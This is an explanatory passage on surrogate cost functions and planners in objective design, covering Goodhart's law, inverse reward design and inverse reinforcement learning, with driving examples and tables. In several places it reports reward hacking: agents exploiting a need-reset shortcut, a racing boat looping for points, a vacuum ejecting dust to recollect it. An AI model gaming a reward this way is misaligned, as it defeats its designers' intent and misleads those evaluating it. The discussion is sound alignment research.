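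Such tuning doesn't protect against options that were missing from the tests. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for a reward to add to the task's own, choosing candidates by how often agents succeeded during training. The agent had simulated "needs" and earned the added reward as they fell. Four kinds of event each relieved a need: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box.

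Metoyer then retrained agents with the chosen reward on a task that involved a key and a locked door, but gave them an extra action that reset every need to zero without penalty. Average success over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Agents with only the task's own reward had averaged 0.286, so adding the chosen reward now made performance worse. One reset at the start gave agents as much added reward as they could get in a whole episode, so picking up the key or opening the door afterward brought no more of it. Late in training, the agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen actions at random. This suggests that they failed mainly because the added reward no longer guided them, rather than because they kept using the reset.

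The learning algorithm was the same throughout, so this was a new option, not a better planner. A better planner can have a similar effect, though, by finding options that already existed but the old planner missed. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable shortcuts in the search, so that the search can reject rewards that encourage them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several other proposals for misspecified objectives, which restrict how strongly a system can optimise. For a car with a tuned surrogate, that could mean keeping the old planning horizon on a faster computer until the surrogate has passed new tests.

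## What this means for trusting a specified objective

A car's behaviour depends on both its cost function and its planner, so an engineer who infers the behaviour from the cost function alone, or vice versa, can be wrong.

### Four inferences that fail

A car with the correct cost function can still drive badly. In the slow-truck example, the two-step planner that minimises the true cost stays behind the truck. Jain and colleagues conclude from their driving tests that such planners can fail consistently even when the cost accurately encodes what the task requires.

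Bad driving doesn't show that the cost is wrong, either. A designer who watches the car sit behind the truck may raise the penalty for lost time from 1 to 2 per step. The new penalty works in a surrogate cost for planning, but it would make the evaluating cost wrong. Waiting two steps for a truck that is about to turn off would score 4 instead of 2, so a needless lane change, at 3, would look better than waiting.

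To find out whether the planner or the cost function is at fault, the designer can score the bad rollout and a better one with the same cost function. The planner is at fault if the better rollout has the lower cost, and the cost function is at fault if the bad one does. This check requires the designer to think of a better rollout. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a boat in a racing game that looped in place to collect points instead of winning the race. If looping earns more points than winning, a better planner will only loop more efficiently. DeepMind (2020) attributes this kind of behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the algorithm, which is right for the boat but wrong for the car behind the truck.

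Good driving can also give a false impression of the objective. In the crosswind example, the car stays in the middle of its lane while minimising a cost function that puts the ideal position 2 units to windward. Good behaviour can also leave parts of a cost function untested. If a robot has only ever crossed dirt and grass, it behaves the same whatever penalty its cost function assigns to lava.

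Finally, a designer still needs the true cost after finding a surrogate that works. If the designer of the crosswind controller keeps only the surrogate, $(x'+2)^2 + u^2$, and later installs a planner with an unlimited horizon and a correct model, the new planner will optimize the surrogate instead of the true cost.

| Planner using the surrogate | Car settles at | Surrogate cost per step | True cost per step |
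|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no wind in model | $x = 0$ | 5 | 1 |
| Unlimited horizon, wind in model | $x = -2$ | 1 | 5 |

The new planner is five times better by the surrogate cost but five times worse by the true cost. A designer who had discarded the true cost would have no way to tell that the planner had become worse.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The table shows a small case of *Goodhart's law*: a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. In AI, one form of this is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward by exploiting a gap between the reward and what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect it again.

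In such cases, a proxy replaces a target that nobody knows exactly or that nobody measures. The vacuum cleaner's reward counts dust collected, while the owner wants a clean floor. But in the driving tests, the designer knew the target, and the search rejected surrogates that scored poorly on it.

This protection covers only the conditions the designer tested. Outside them, a surrogate is like any other proxy for the true cost. Suppose the designer tests the two-step truck planner only behind trucks that stay for the whole task. Charges of 2 and 3.5 per step both make the car change lane at once, so both score 3 and the search can't distinguish between them. If the car then meets a truck that turns off after one step, it waits with the charge of 2, at a true cost of 1. With the charge of 3.5 it changes lane, at a true cost of 3, which is worse than planning with the true cost.

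The measurement is also reliable only if the evaluating cost is correct. Suppose motorcyclists often ride alongside, so changing lane really costs 20 on average, but the designer forgot them and wrote 3. The planner that minimises this mistaken cost stays behind the truck, at a real cost of 15. Tuning then finds a surrogate that makes the car change lane. The recorded cost falls from 15 to 3, while the real cost rises to 20. Myopia had hidden the mistake, much as a reasoning flaw hides a bad objective in suboptimality alignment, and tuning removed the myopia. Trying more surrogates would not help, because tuning would still use the same mistaken cost to choose among them.

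Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, describe a training method with the same strength and the same limit. The designer supplies a simple primary reward, such as 1 for reaching a goal, and an auxiliary reward that gives hints along the way. The agent learns from a blend of the two, for example

$$r_\phi(s,a) = f_{\phi_1}(s,a) + \phi_2\, r_{\text{primary}}(s,a) + \phi_3\, r_{\text{aux}}(s,a),$$

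where $f_{\phi_1}$ is a further adjustable term. An outer loop adjusts the blend according to how well the resulting behaviour scores on the primary reward alone. If the hints mislead the agent, the outer loop can set $\phi_3$ to zero. In their experiments, the method still found high-performing behaviour when the hints were bad. It has no equivalent defence against a bad primary reward, because nothing in the method scores that.

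### Whether the planner's cost should be readable

In the merging scenario of Jain and colleagues, the surrogate that got the car into the right-hand lane penalized collisions less than the true cost did, and penalized distance from that lane more. A safety inspector who read the surrogate as a list of priorities would underestimate how much the designer cared about collisions.

One response is that the planner's cost function should remain a readable statement of the designer's intent, because it ranks the car's plans on the road. If the car meets a tighter gap than any in the tests, it will weigh the risk using the reduced collision penalty, regardless of the cost function the designer uses for evaluation. People can also object to a penalty they can read before the car goes on the road.

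The opposing view is that intent belongs in the evaluating cost, and that the planner's cost is a setting like the planning horizon. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gave this view a formal basis. The paper treats the utility function as external to the agent. The function defines the designer's problem, and the agent's program need not contain a copy of it. The best program is the one with the highest expected utility on the given machine and range of environments. On this account, the weights in the planner's cost are part of the program, and the designer should judge them by their results.

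Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, separate the designer from the agent in a similar way. They ask when maximising a sum of rewards can express a goal, which they define as a set of preferences over possible histories. They find that the preferences must satisfy five axioms: the four standard ones of expected utility theory, and one about how an extra step at the start of two histories scales the preference between them. They apply this result both to agents with their own goals and to designers with a goal for a separate agent. The designer may observe more than the agent, so an evaluating cost could include passengers' complaints about a rough ride even if the car cannot sense them.

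Bowling and colleagues also distinguish expressing a goal from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. This distinction supports putting intent in the evaluating cost, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because in their account the designer still gives the agent a reward that reflects the designer's preferences. The theorem establishes when a correct reward exists, but it doesn't establish whether a planner with a short horizon should maximise that reward.

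A readable objective is also less useful than it seems. Someone who reads the truck planner's true cost would expect the car to overtake, but it doesn't. Booth and colleagues found that even experts typically judged each state-action pair separately, although the agent maximises total reward over time, and that this led them to write rewards that specified the wrong task.

The second view seems right about where designers should state their intent, but engineers still have good reason to read the planner's cost function. Its low collision penalty is poor evidence of the designer's priorities, but it is a good reason to test the car in tighter gaps.

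### What a written cost reveals about intent

Inferring preferences from a tuned cost can also give the wrong trade-offs. The truck surrogate assigns a cost of 2 to each step behind the truck and 3 to a lane change, so a lane change is equivalent to 1.5 steps of delay, whereas in the true cost it is equivalent to three. The surrogate's ratio isn't meaningful, because many other values would have worked equally well.

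Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpreting it in the context for which the designer wrote it. They call the problem *inverse reward design*. Its main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\,\big]\Big).$$

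$\tilde w$ are the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights they really want, and $\tilde M$ the environment they had in mind. $\xi$ is one run of the robot, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features of that run, such as steps on grass. $\pi$ is how the designer expects the robot to behave, and a larger $\beta$ means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

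"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a grid. The designer wrote a reward for maps of dirt and grass, but the test maps also contained 5% lava. A robot that took the reward literally could drive through the lava. The robot that used inverse reward design inferred that the written weight on lava gave no information about what the designer wanted, because any weight would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's maps. It then chose plans that did well under the worst of the plausible rewards, and so avoided lava. This worked reliably when the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, and less well when the reward depended on a classifier that had never seen lava. The same caution would also keep the robot away from valuable things it had not seen before, such as a pot of gold.

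In inverse reward design, the problem Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study, the written reward differs from the true one because the designer makes mistakes. They contrast this with Sorg and colleagues' optimal reward design, where the difference comes from the agent's limits. The formula could cover both, since $\pi$ can describe any planner, but the choice of $\pi$ can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose a reader finds a charge of 1 per step of delay in the truck planner's code and wants to infer the designer's true cost of delay. The inference depends on whether the designer was stating an aim or tuning a setting. Lane changes cost 3 and the task lasts 15 steps, so overtaking is worthwhile if a step of delay costs more than 0.2. If the designer was expecting a planner that looks all 15 steps ahead, a charge of 1 would make the car overtake, so the designer probably puts the cost of delay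 above 0.2. If the designer tuned the charge on the two-step planner, where a charge of 1 makes the car stay in its lane, the reader should infer that the designer wanted it to stay and puts the cost below 0.2.

A reader therefore needs to know how the designer arrived at the cost. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes this requirement explicit by assuming, in its inference, that the agent's behaviour under each reward is known. Having more than one written reward can also help. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats them all as evidence about a single true reward. Surrogates tuned for different scenarios might be combined in the same way, provided the inference accounts for the planner's limits.

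### What behaviour reveals about goals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour instead of from code. It faces the same difficulty, because different pairs of reward and planner can produce the same behaviour. An observer who sees the car stay behind the truck for 15 steps, and assumes that it plans for the whole task, will conclude that the charge for each step of delay is less than 0.2, which rules out the true charge of 1. An observer who knows that the car plans two steps ahead will conclude only that the charge is less than 1.5.

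Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect of such mistakes with simulated people whose limits they controlled. Assuming that a person with a systematic limit makes only random errors could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Knowing the type of limit was often enough, even when its assumed degree was wrong. For short-sighted people, assuming even the wrong kind of short-sightedness also helped, such as heavy discounting instead of a fixed horizon.

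An observer who knew the limit exactly could learn more from short-sighted behaviour than from far-sighted behaviour. In one test, a simulated driver used MPC with one of four sets of reward weights, and the observer tried to work out which.

| Planning horizon | Information gained (maximum 1.39) | Similarity of recovered weights to true ones (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
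| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged between two other cars whatever the weights were, so the observer learned almost nothing about them. With the shorter horizons, a driver with a strong preference for speed overtook by going off the road. At a horizon of 3, the observer gained about 0.69 nats of information, equivalent to ruling out two of the four candidates.

Theoretical results are less encouraging about approximate models of the planner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that nearly all the usual models of behaviour are sensitive to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, which correspond roughly to myopia and model error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred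 reward, although the 2022 paper had suggested that nearly correct values would presumably give nearly correct results. This doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues, who measured average results in small simulated worlds, but their results may not carry over to other settings.

In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) studied a receding-horizon planner with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The observer knew the planner's model and its horizon of 10 steps. Each method had to use eight observed actions to predict what the planner would do in 1,000 new states when its horizon was shorter. The table gives the average error.

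| Method | Horizon 4 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 4, noisy data | Horizon 2, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the cost, allowing for replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Infer the cost, treating the actions as one plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Copy the behaviour without inferring a cost | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

Allowing for replanning halved the error when the data were exact, but most of that advantage disappeared with 5% noise in the actions. Inferring a cost was consistently better than copying behaviour, because the observer could plan again with the inferred cost at the new horizon.

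Their results also show why even the best method made errors with exact data. The cost had three unknown numbers, but the planner's response to its state had only two, so no amount of data from one horizon could identify the cost. Several costs fit the behaviour perfectly at a horizon of 10 but lead to different actions at a horizon of 2. An inferred cost that predicts one planner's actions well may therefore fail to predict those of a successor with a different horizon. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive more general bounds on how well an observer can predict an agent in new environments from its behaviour alone, assuming that a world model guides the agent.

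With real people, the observer doesn't know the horizon either. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred both a reward and a planning depth that could change from moment to moment, using data from 52 people in a simulated road-crossing task and 47 in a simulated overtaking task. Their method predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time in the first task and 72% in the second, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The inferred reward was consistent with the standard method's, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the model of planning. Nobody knows these people's true rewards, so better predictions don't show that the inferred reward is correct.

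### What to record

Much of this guesswork is unnecessary if the designer writes down what each function is for. For the truck controller, the record could be short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| True cost | 1 per step behind the truck, 3 per lane change, summed over 15 steps |
| Surrogate | 2 per step behind the truck, 3 per lane change; chosen by test, not a statement of priorities |
| Planner | Looks 2 steps ahead, no terminal cost, compares every plan, replans at every step |
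| Model | Exact for the next 2 steps, no information beyond them |
| Conditions tested | Trucks that turn off after 1 to 6 steps, all equally likely |
| Results | Average true cost 2.67 with the surrogate and 3.50 with the true cost; surrogate worse when the truck leaves after 2 steps |

The true cost should change only when the designer's aims change or someone finds a mistake in it. If the planner, the model or the expected conditions change, the designer should compare the surrogate with the true cost again. The designer should also keep the rejected candidates, since one of them may suit the next planner better.
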